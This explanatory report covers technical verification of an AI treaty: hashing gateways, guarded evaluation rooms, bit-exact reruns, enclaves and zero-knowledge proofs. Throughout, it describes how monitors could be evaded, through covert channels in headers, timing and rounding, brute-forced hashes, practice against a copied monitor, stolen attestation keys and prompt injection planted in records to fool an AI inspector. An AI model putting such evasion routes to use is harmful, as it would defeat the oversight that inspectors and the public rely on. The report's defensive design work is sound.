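Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens must go into each hash to prevent this. They assume an attacker with one Bitcoin-mining chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. In that month, the attacker could try every sequence of three tokens and about a third of all sequences of four. Because real text is more predictable than random tokens, they also consider an attacker who tries only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, and who could therefore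 cover every likely sequence of six tokens and about half of the likely sequences of seven. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

They rely on bundling and on details such as timestamps, which the inspectorate may not know exactly, rather than adding a secret random number. They acknowledge that future formats might leave out such details. Cankaya's overview of a full treaty system also describes hashing packets in groups, but leaves open how many should go into each hash.

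Bundling probably protects most text, but the estimate of 1,000 options per token overstates that protection. An attacker with a good language model could try the most probable sentences first, and many answers begin with stock phrases. Bundling also does little to stop an attacker who already has a copy of a document from hashing it in the expected format to find out whether it passed through the data center. A secret random number for each bundle would prevent both attacks. The host could supply the number to the gateway and store it with the record, and could still check every hash the gateway produced.

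### The path of a packet through the gateway

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and the model's answer begins with "Hello". The server wraps this token in about 200 bytes of formatting and sends it out in a packet, which has a header with delivery information and a payload with the content. The packet reaches the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed before the data center encrypts it for the internet.

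The gateway first overwrites any header fields that a host could use to smuggle out the results of secret work, for example by choosing port 5000 to signal a zero and 5001 to signal a one. It replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate these, the host's device and the inspectorate's device each commit to a number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a host could otherwise send a message by varying the gaps between them.

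A processor that the inspectorate trusts then hashes the payload together with the payloads of other packets in the same group. Only the hash goes to the inspectorate, through a dedicated optical fiber.

The host has no reason to trust this processor, which has just seen the host's customer data in readable form. The designers therefore put an optical splitter on the fiber to give the host a copy of everything the inspectorate receives. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together. The host calculates the hash from its own copy of the traffic and checks that it matches the processor's hash. If the processor tried to add a customer's prompt to its output, the host would see it.

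The inspectorate's processor could also leak information through the timing of its hashes, so the hashes pass through a device controlled by the host, which forwards them at its own pace. A second splitter lets the inspectorate's processor confirm that the host's device has not changed them. This arrangement avoids the main obstacle for the warhead devices, which was that each side had to trust the other's chips. Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics, and Cankaya expects that inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

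The inspectorate stores each hash and its arrival time. The host stores the full text and an index showing what went into each hash. If each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.

Months later, the inspectorate might select that hash for a challenge. The host looks it up in the index and sends both prompts and the relevant parts of both answers to the evaluation room. Computers there rebuild the 150 payloads and hash them again. A match proves that the host has produced the original record, and the computers can then check whether the work was permitted. If the record is missing or does not match, the host fails the challenge.

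Matching records can still contain hidden messages. Rerunning a model may give slightly different results because of rounding, so a checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a host could encode information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these discrepancies could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak and suggest making the computation exactly repeatable, which some recent software already does.

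The gateway also works only if it is the only way for data to leave the building, and it doesn't directly detect secret computation whose results stay inside. Its designers have simulated part of it in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A single large data center link carries 100 gigabits a second, though other engineers have built header-cleaning devices that work at that speed. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a workshop of about 40 people discussed plans for small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts, but the field is short of money and engineers.

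### How much storage it would take

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage the inspectorate would need for a site with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They deliberately assume the most wasteful arrangement, with one packet and one hash for every token. The site would then generate about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year. At 32 bytes each, these hashes would take up 200 petabytes, or 200 million gigabytes.

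The host would have to store 200 bytes for every token, or 1,260 petabytes a year. With 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the designers estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. This excludes the servers, electricity and backup copies the archive would also need, but compressing the data and removing repeated formatting could shrink the archive by orders of magnitude. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the inspectorate's share to 2 petabytes.

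But larger bundles mean more computation for each challenge, because the evaluation room has to rerun everything in the bundle. Cankaya and colleagues give the extreme case of one hash for a whole month of traffic. The inspectorate would have almost nothing to store, but a single challenge would mean rerunning the whole month.

### How many records to challenge

The inspectorate does not need to check every record. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records are false, and that inspectors pick one at random. The chance that they pick an honest record, and so miss the cheating, is 1 − *p*. If they pick *k* records independently, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

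1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, *p* is 0.001. With 3,200 challenges, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so inspectors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. About 4,600 challenges would raise this to 99%.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so the same 3,200 challenges work as well for a quadrillion records as for a million. This is why random checks are practical at a large data center. If a site with 100,000 chips produced its records evenly, 0.1% of the records would come from 100 chips.

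The formula assumes that the host cannot predict which records inspectors will choose. Commitments help because the host has to fix its records before it learns which ones it must produce. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false record they examine. If they recognized only half, 3,200 challenges would give them an 80% chance of detecting at least one.

Rare violations are much harder to find. If a host hid 1,000 forbidden answers among a billion records, 3,200 random challenges would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. Reaching 96% would take about 3.2 million challenges. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day, so that many challenges may be feasible, but they would require a much larger evaluation room.

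Inspectors would do better if they knew where to look. If a tip from an intelligence agency narrowed the search to an hour with a million records, and all 1,000 forbidden answers were among them, 3,200 challenges would again have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya also suggests that the host could label its hashes, for example as chatbot answers or file downloads, so that inspectors could choose which kind to challenge. The evaluation room would check whether the labels were accurate.

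### Why random checks can deter cheating

Even a modest chance of detection may deter a host that would lose far more by getting caught than it would gain by cheating. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for a party that will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Cankaya, citing the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, argues that such a host won't cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. With a 96% chance of detection, the loss needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but with a 0.3% chance, it would have to be more than 300 times as large.

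A defender has to stop every attempt by an attacker who doesn't mind discovery, because the attacker can keep trying until something works. A host acting covertly can't keep trying, because a single failure exposes it. Nuclear safeguards use similar reasoning. The IAEA model agreement provides for random sampling, and one of its stated aims is to deter states from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection".

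Stored records make cheating riskier still, because the inspectorate can check them again later. Cankaya points out that a host would have to deceive both today's checking software and whatever inspectors use in the future. However, a host can secretly build a copy of the monitoring system to practice on, and might then attempt only the tricks that worked reliably against the copy.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection. Frequent checks will not deter a host that expects other states to accept an excuse or impose only weak penalties, or one that believes secret AI work would give it a decisive military advantage before anyone could respond.

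### What the host has to store

Under this design, the host stores the data instead of the inspectorate and takes on much of the risk of theft. The host may not want the data either. Baker and colleagues note that prompts can include medical records or classified intelligence, and that storing them may conflict with data protection law. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let certain customers choose to have none of their data retained. A treaty that required hosts to keep every prompt available would end that option and create an archive that might not otherwise exist.

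Cost is a smaller concern. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model on it. They also suggest five ways to reduce the risk to confidentiality, and a treaty could combine them.

Two options shift responsibility for the data from the host to its customers. Large customers, such as a hospital group or a defense ministry, could keep their own logs and produce them when challenged. Small customers could confirm that their use was permitted, without storing anything. A host could disguise a large violation as small customers' use only if a great many of them colluded, and inspectors would check the identities of a sample to confirm that they were small. But small customers might not notice if the host served them a somewhat smaller model than it claimed and used the spare computing power for something else.

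The host could also make the archive harder to steal by storing it encrypted in a physically secure building or by keeping it in the customer's own country. Neither would reduce the evidence, as long as the host could still decrypt the records for a challenge.

A fourth option is to delete records quickly, perhaps within days if inspectors have found no discrepancies. This would greatly reduce what a thief could take, but inspectors could no longer re-examine old records with better software. By contrast, the IAEA model agreement for nuclear inspections requires states to keep their records for at least five years, although accounts of nuclear material are far smaller and less revealing than logs of prompts. Five years of AI records would come to 6,300 petabytes under the wasteful assumptions of Cankaya and colleagues.

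The last option is to store only a random sample, for example by having the host keep just the records whose hashes fall within a certain range. Baker and colleagues warn that the host could then make tiny changes to an image or another input until the hash of a forbidden record fell outside the range. A host that could freely choose the random number in each commitment could do the same by varying that number, so a treaty would have to fix those numbers in advance.

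Baker and colleagues consider it more feasible for the inspectorate to choose from the hashes without seeing the data, after which the host would store only the chosen records. A host that learns the choice while it is still processing requests could change its behavior in response, so the inspectorate could wait until the end of each day and then pick 3,200 hashes. If each covered 100 packets of 200 bytes, the host would have to keep about 64 megabytes of the day's output, plus the prompts and settings needed to rerun it, instead of about 3.5 petabytes. The host could delete everything else, but if evidence of a violation emerged a month later, the relevant records would almost certainly be gone.

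## Reducing records to a verdict inside the facility

If inspectors read challenged records themselves, the inspectorate would obtain the prompts and weights that hashing was supposed to keep from it. Cankaya's working paper therefore proposes sending the records to the evaluation room, which both sides guard and which releases only a short, agreed answer. Nobody has built such a room, but researchers have tested some of the methods it would need, particularly for rerunning AI workloads.

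### From challenge to verdict

Suppose the inspectorate challenges a hash that covers parts of two chatbot answers. It sends the challenge into the room over a one-way optical link. An optical isolator blocks light from coming back. The sending end also has no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The host can put splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for any signal going the wrong way.

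The host then supplies the original text, the index entries that show which requests it belongs to, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. Splitters send identical copies to at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware and software from separate suppliers, and none is connected to an outside network. Cankaya estimates that the whole room could be as small as three server racks.

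Each cluster works independently. It first checks that the record matches the challenged hash and the host's index. It then reruns the declared model on the recorded prompts to see whether it produces the recorded answers. Finally, it checks the work against the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answers show a banned use.

The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. An agreed result leaves through the same kind of host-controlled device and splitters as the gateway's hashes. If the clusters find no problem, the result might contain only the challenged hashes. If they find a violation, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious records without revealing their contents.

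Three kinds of failure would end the check early:

- The host cannot produce a record that matches the hash. It has then failed the challenge outright.
- The record matches, but the rerun gives a different answer. The host may have lied about the work or the equipment, or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.
- The clusters disagree. No verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

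Cankaya considers the form of that investigation partly a political question and leaves it open.

Under this design, sensitive records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But the room puts programmable computers controlled by the inspectorate in contact with the host's weights and customer data. It would therefore need stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the data center, and a state with dozens of data centers might have to guard dozens of rooms. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the host would then have to send its records to them securely. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the equipment safely.

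### Comparing answers instead of trusting chips

Warhead researchers spent decades trying to build a single machine that both sides could trust. Cankaya recommends that AI researchers largely stop trying to make complex chips that meet the same standard. In the evaluation room, each side has to trust only its own cluster and the optical parts that copy data or control which way it flows. Either side could remove one of these optical parts at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

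If the inspectorate has altered its cluster to hide part of the host's weights in the verdict, its output will not match that of the host's cluster, which calculates the verdict from the same inputs. If the host has altered its own cluster to approve a forbidden model, the inspectorate's cluster will produce a different verdict. A cheater would have to corrupt every cluster in the same way at the same time to get a false verdict out of the room.

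This protection depends on the clusters not sharing a weakness, so their builders should use separate suppliers and as little common code as possible. The verdict must also have a rigid format, so that honest clusters produce identical messages and a dishonest one cannot hide information in its message.

The agreement requirement gives a guilty host a way to block a finding. If its cluster returns a different verdict, the inspectorate learns only that the clusters disagreed. That would look suspicious, especially if the third party's cluster matched the inspectorate's, but it is weaker evidence than an agreed finding. A treaty could instead release any verdict that two of the three clusters support, but the host would then risk the inspectorate and the third party colluding to extract its secrets.

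Aircraft and spacecraft use redundant computers that compare results, mainly to catch accidental faults. The closest security precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a small "sentry" device that sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. It repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases only output it has verified. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype whose circuit takes only 3,543 lines of code to describe. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, and rival states would not have one.

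A device this simple could not run a large AI model. Each side would therefore pair a small, carefully checked device with fast AI chips that it does not have to trust. The small device gives the chips the model and the prompt, then compares their result with the one the host has claimed. It withholds the claimed result from the chips so that a compromised chip cannot copy it and has to do the computation to produce a match.

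This arrangement could let an inspectorate use AI chips made by a rival, but if the host's chips and the inspectorate's share a hidden flaw, both could still produce the same false result. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the host also convert its code to run on a type of chip the inspectorate trusts.

### A cluster that each side secures for its own purpose

Baker and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, the "trusted cluster", which needs only one set of computers. The inspectorate supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The host controls what leaves the area around them. It can block radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and its guards can check that departing operators carry no storage devices and that screens show only what they should. The host also limits how much data comes out. Someone could still bribe a guard,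 but the host already accepts that risk in its own data centers.

The host can confirm that the verdict is short but may be unable to check whether it is correct. If the inspectorate's computers reported a violation that never happened, the host would have no second cluster, like the one it would have in the evaluation room, to produce a contradicting answer.

However, a trusted cluster lets the inspectorate keep some of its tests secret. In the evaluation room, the host's cluster has to run the same checks as the other clusters, so the host can presumably study them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the tests and keeping others confidential, because outside experts can find flaws in a published test, but a host can also use it to plan how to cheat.

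A trusted cluster could stand outside the host's data center and serve several sites, but sensitive records would then have to travel to it. This too is only a proposal, and Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster among the main remaining tasks.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Both arrangements rely on rerunning the host's work, but an honest rerun may not match the original. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which running the same prompt through a large model 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs. The model was set to choose the most likely token every time, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

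The main cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are processing together in a batch. A different order can change the rounding slightly. That can be enough to make the model choose a different token when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

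If inspectors tolerate such differences, the host can hide messages in them, as the hashing gateway's designers warned. The host can also blame a failed check on rounding. And if the clusters in the evaluation room round differently, their results may not match even when nobody has cheated.

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact reruns and consider all of them fairly easy to remove. Several can be removed through record-keeping or agreement. For example, the host can save the numbers that control deliberate randomness, and both sides can use the same rounding rules. If a model routes a request differently depending on what else is in the batch, inspectors can rerun the whole batch. Hardware errors are rare enough that inspectors can repeat a suspicious calculation.

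The simplest solution proposed for totals that vary with the order of addition is to use whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. But common whole-number formats may not solve the problem, because the software often converts between them and ordinary decimals. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. With one 8-bit format, the values changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered them by only about 0.0000001.

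### Measuring how far a rerun differs

Karvonen and colleagues accept that reruns will differ slightly and test whether the differences are too large. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software then adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so inspectors who have the seed can reproduce them.

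Inspectors feed the host's entire answer through the model at once, which is several times more efficient than generating it again. At each position, they check whether the host's token has the highest total and, if not, measure how far it fell short. Occasional small shortfalls are probably due to rounding, but repeated large ones suggest that the host used a different model or different settings.

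Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest setups. When they compressed a model to 4 bits per weight, as a host might do to save computing power, the method distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A milder change, compressing the model's temporary memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

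If the host also saves short fingerprints of the model's internal values, inspectors can detect the 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But these fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a host could produce text by some other means and run it through the approved model to generate valid fingerprints.

The check could not reliably detect some small changes when it used different chips from the original run. For the largest model, the standard score could not distinguish honest variation from a randomness setting raised from 1.0 to 1.1. Such a check could therefore catch a host that substituted a substantially different model, but it would leave some room for hidden messages and disputes.

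### Reproducing every rounding error

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of these differences are predictable. The hardware, the software and the size of the job determine the order of addition, so running the same job under the same conditions gives exactly the same bits. To repeat a computation, inspectors need to know five things:

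- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the host divided the work among its chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. In Cankaya's experiments, the contents of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so inspectors could rerun one customer's request without seeing anyone else's, unless the model routes requests according to the rest of the batch. The only unpredictable results came from certain software for compressed models, in which parallel processes add to the same total in an order that varies. Switching to different software for the same format solved the problem.

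Inspectors do not need the same chips as the host. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA AI chips. In one test on a small language model with a 4,000-token text, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values compared in one block of the model. The main exception was the H100 chip with very short texts, for which NVIDIA's software sometimes uses a proprietary routine. In one such case, the program got about 38% of the values in one step wrong. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate system that exactly reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, both for training and for answering requests.

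Exact reruns may also expose hidden work. If a host secretly adds forbidden requests to a batch of permitted ones, the larger batch often changes the rounding in the permitted answers, which then don't match a rerun at the declared batch size. When Cankaya reran work on a different generation of chip without correcting for the hardware, the effect of batch size was undetectable because it was about as large as the difference between the chips. An exact rerun removes that difference.

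This does not always work, because some batch sizes produce identical results. Some newer software, such as that used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, gives the same result for every batch size. Such software makes honest reruns easier but removes this evidence of hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require hosts to use software whose results depend on batch size.

The biggest gap is training, because Cankaya tested only how models answer requests. Training uses additional operations that may add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can replace these with predictable versions, and some already do, but nobody has yet shown an exact rerun of a large training run on different hardware. The emulator also doesn't yet cover chips from companies other than NVIDIA or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most of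 the leading models. Cankaya expects it could be extended to both.

The number of processors needed depends on how many records inspectors check and how slow it is to imitate the rounding. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a daily sample of 3,200 requests, each with about 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer. Three high-end server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Imitating the rounding would probably multiply this by at least ten, to about 30 processors.

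That multiplier is uncertain. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips has an overhead of around 10,000 times, which would mean 30,000 processors instead of 30. Cankaya's program imitates only the arithmetic, which should take less computing than imitating a whole chip, but it is an unoptimized proof of concept. Finding very rare violations would also take a larger sample. Running 3.2 million challenges would require 1,000 times as much computing as running 3,200, so an evaluation room for them would probably need AI chips.

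### Is the model approved, and is the use banned?

A successful rerun shows that the host has described a computation correctly, but the computation may still break the treaty. Checking some rules gives a definite answer. For example, each cluster can check whether a model is on the approved list by hashing the model's weights and looking for the hash there. Honest clusters will always agree, and the answer doesn't depend on what the prompts mean. Deciding whether to approve a model is harder, but states could do that before the host deploys it.

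Enforcing a ban on certain uses requires judgment. A request to write the same political message in fifty voices could come from a campaign testing advertisements or from a foreign influence operation. The text alone may not show which, and a keyword search could miss a request that avoids the obvious words.

Baker and colleagues discuss three ways to make such judgments. Inspectors could write fixed tests in advance, but they would have to anticipate what violations look like. Human auditors could follow up on suspicious findings, but they would remember the host's secrets. Physically isolating volunteer auditors might reduce that risk. AI auditors could also follow up, and operators could wipe their memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but inspectors would also need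 evidence that the systems resist deliberate deception.

Cankaya describes three existing systems that do parts of this job:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model. It reads measurements from AI chips, such as power use and temperature, and returns a verdict with a confidence level and the evidence for it. In a demonstration, it classified work as training or answering requests and estimated the size of the model.
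- Anthropic's Clio analyzes how customers use Claude and gives staff only high-level summaries. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect it to automatic enforcement.
- Agentic Witnessing uses a language model to read private files and answer questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It relies on enclaves, protected areas of a chip, to keep the files secret.

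These systems show that an AI inspector can interpret technical measurements, find patterns of misuse in real conversations, and limit its answer to a few words. None of them tests the whole task, which is to judge reliably whether a hostile state's records show a banned use. The host could also plant text in its records to manipulate the AI inspector, an attack called prompt injection. Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open research problem.

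The requirement that all clusters agree is also hard to meet when they make judgments. Suppose each cluster uses a different AI inspector, and each makes independent mistakes on 1% of records. With 3,200 records a day, the clusters would disagree about 95 times a day, even if nobody cheated. They could all run the same AI inspector and use exact reruns to ensure they got the same answer, but then a trick that fooled one cluster would fool all of them, and the host could practice such tricks on its own copy of the inspector.

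A treaty could let AI inspectors flag records for further investigation without letting them declare a violation. It could also let them answer "unsure" in difficult cases instead of forcing a yes or no. Both options would reduce the harm from a mistaken judgment, but someone would then have to examine the flagged records more closely, and the host might have to reveal more of them.

### What carries over from warhead inspection

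Cankaya cites the warhead systems CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the evaluation room. Experience with such systems suggests that the two sides should agree on the possible answers before they build anything, and that each should be able to examine the parts that control the output.

Computers can copy digital records perfectly, which gives an AI inspectorate a major advantage over warhead inspectors. Three clusters can receive identical records and should produce identical results. Warhead inspectors need a tolerance because radiation measurements always include random noise, but checking a model's hash against a list requires none.

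Even a perfect copy of a record is not evidence of where the record came from. Warhead inspectors can watch a sealed container all the way from the missile to the detector. But checks in the evaluation room depend on the gateway having hashed the real traffic, and on guards and sensors to ensure that no traffic bypassed it.

The checking program is also far more complex than the software in a warhead system, which can be very simple because the system makes one fixed type of measurement. An evaluation room has to reassemble network traffic, run some of the largest AI models and interpret what people asked them to do.

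AI software and treaty rules would also keep changing. A warhead detector can use the same test for decades because the physics of plutonium stays the same, but AI companies often update their models and the software that runs them, and an exact rerun needs the right version of each. If states banned a new use, inspectors would need a new screening program.

Cankaya therefore wants the room to accept new programs without new hardware. A small device could block any program that the host and the inspectorate had not both signed. This would stop the inspectorate from secretly installing a program to search for trade secrets, but it would also let the host delay a new test by refusing to sign. A treaty would need a deadline for approving programs and a way to settle objections. In the meantime, the host could keep the disputed records so that the new program could check them once both sides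 had approved it.

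## Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as substitutes for a guarded room

An evaluation room needs guards, duplicate computers and space at or near every data center. Two technologies could in principle give a trustworthy verdict without such a room: enclaves, which are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner, and mathematical zero-knowledge proofs. Companies already sell enclaves, and proofs for AI models take much less computation than they did in 2024, but nobody has used either to verify a treaty.

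### How an enclave produces a verdict

A paper from Anthropic on confidential inference lists three basic properties of an enclave: not even the operating system can read its memory, nobody can pause or trace the program inside it, and the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies that program.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties that distrust each other can use these properties. Under a treaty, the steps would be roughly as follows:

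1. The host and the inspectorate both read the source code of a checking program and approve it.
2. One of them starts the enclave. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, up to the checking program itself.
3. The chip signs these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
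4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. It also checks that the attestation includes a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
5. The host sends in its records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The inspectorate can send in secret tests the same way.
6. The enclave runs the program, signs the verdict and shuts down, which destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

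Both sides have to trust that the chip's manufacturer designed it correctly, kept its certification keys safe and did not help the other side cheat. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign attestations for programs that never ran. The main manufacturers, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, are all American, so a treaty between the United States and China would require China to trust that none of them had given its keys to the US government.

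### Two pilots

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, simulated a safety test in which the institute would hide its questions and Anthropic would hide its model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test program using dummy questions and a dummy model. The two sides then approved the code, checked the attestation and sent their encrypted material to an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test.

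The pilot used GPT-2, a small, public model, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot therefore did not achieve its main goal of protecting confidential material from two organizations.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a second pilot, in which Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished prompts. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. They did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the prompts.

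The evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code was also secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues had planned for the enclave to confirm that any hidden code used only approved mathematical operations, which cannot send data out. But Gemini relies on proprietary operations that were too difficult to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but inspectors from a rival state probably would not.

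### An AI auditor with four answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave for checks that require judgment. The files' owner first hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so that it cannot change a file during the audit. The other party then sends questions. The auditor searches the files, and a simple filter blocks any output except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

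A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 100 billion sessions. But the cap does little to protect small secrets. With a single question, an inspectorate could learn whether a host's navy had asked a model about a particular submarine. A treaty would need to restrict what inspectors may ask as well as set a leakage budget, an agreed limit on how much information checks may release in total.

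Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the system always concluded that the code did not implement it. With the right paper, it usually found a match, and the cases where it did not appeared correct on inspection. It was less consistent on matters of judgment. Three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and of production quality. The code was the same in both runs, but 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Similar inconsistency in judging banned uses would produce many disputed verdicts.

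The prototype also lacked the main protection, because Rowstron only emulated the enclave and the auditor sent material from the files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. A host could not send military prompts out this way, so a real version would have to run a capable model inside the enclave.

Rowstron makes sure that prompt injection by the owner of the files leaves evidence, but does not try to prevent it. Both the owner and the auditor sign a chain of hashes covering everything the auditor reads, and the auditor saves an encrypted log of its reasoning. However, only the owner can decrypt the log, so an inspectorate that suspected the owner of manipulation would need the owner's help to read it.

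### When the host owns the building

People with physical access to the hardware have broken enclaves. Cloud companies can reduce this risk with locked cages and cameras, because they worry mostly about hackers and dishonest employees. Under a treaty, however, the inspected party owns the building and can practice attacks on spare chips for as long as it likes. With one stolen signing key, it could forge a "compliant" verdict from a program that never ran.

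Moving the enclave to the inspectorate's building would reverse the problem, because the inspectorate could then attack the chip to read the host's records. The two sides could instead lock the chip in a cage that both guard, but the cage would be a small evaluation room.

Even an unbroken enclave attests only to what runs inside it. Gloria Z notes that the same machine could run a second, unmonitored program alongside the approved one. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and secretly diverts 1% of this capacity. In about four months, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

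Gloria Z considers today's enclaves too vulnerable for treaty use but thinks most of the flaws can be fixed, and suggests combining enclaves with other checks. A host that forged an attestation would then also have to produce matching power readings and network traffic, and pass random reruns of its work. This is a good reason to use enclaves where they are cheap to add, but they help only if the other checks don't depend on them. If the computers that rerun the work rely on the same manufacturer's enclaves, one stolen certification key could defeat both checks.

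Chips with published designs would reduce the need to trust manufacturers. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some open designs are used in commercial products. Inspectors would still need to confirm that a factory had followed the design.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who made the chip or who owns the building. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, expresses the basic claim as

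*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

Here *W* is the model's weights, *x* the prompt, *r* the seed for any random choices, and *F* the calculation that produces the answer *y* from them. The host publishes a commitment to the weights in advance. The proof then shows that the committed model turns this prompt into this answer. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights and all intermediate values.

To make a proof, the host records the intermediate values of the calculation in a huge table and commits to it. The rules of the calculation become equations between polynomials, which hold only if the table is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one point chosen at random from *q* possibilities misses a false equation with probability at most *d*/*q*. Solberg's system draws most of its random points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a few checks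 can replace a full rerun. The host also has to use random numbers to mask the values it reveals. Solberg's system omits this step and would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

In this basic version, the prompt and answer are public, but under a treaty they would have to be hidden too. The host could instead prove that it knows a prompt and an answer that match the hashes from the gateway, and that an approved model produces that answer from that prompt. At Solberg's measured rate of 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte block, the extra hashing for a 20,000-byte record would add only about a millisecond.

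A proof cannot directly show that a use was permitted, because "influence operation" has no mathematical definition. In principle, the host could prove that an agreed screening model had processed the hidden text and output "permitted", but that output could still be wrong.

### What proofs cost

Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds spent preparing the commitment. Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's system, which does not hide the weights, takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a 4,096-token text on a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof costs about 6 cents and takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's. An ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

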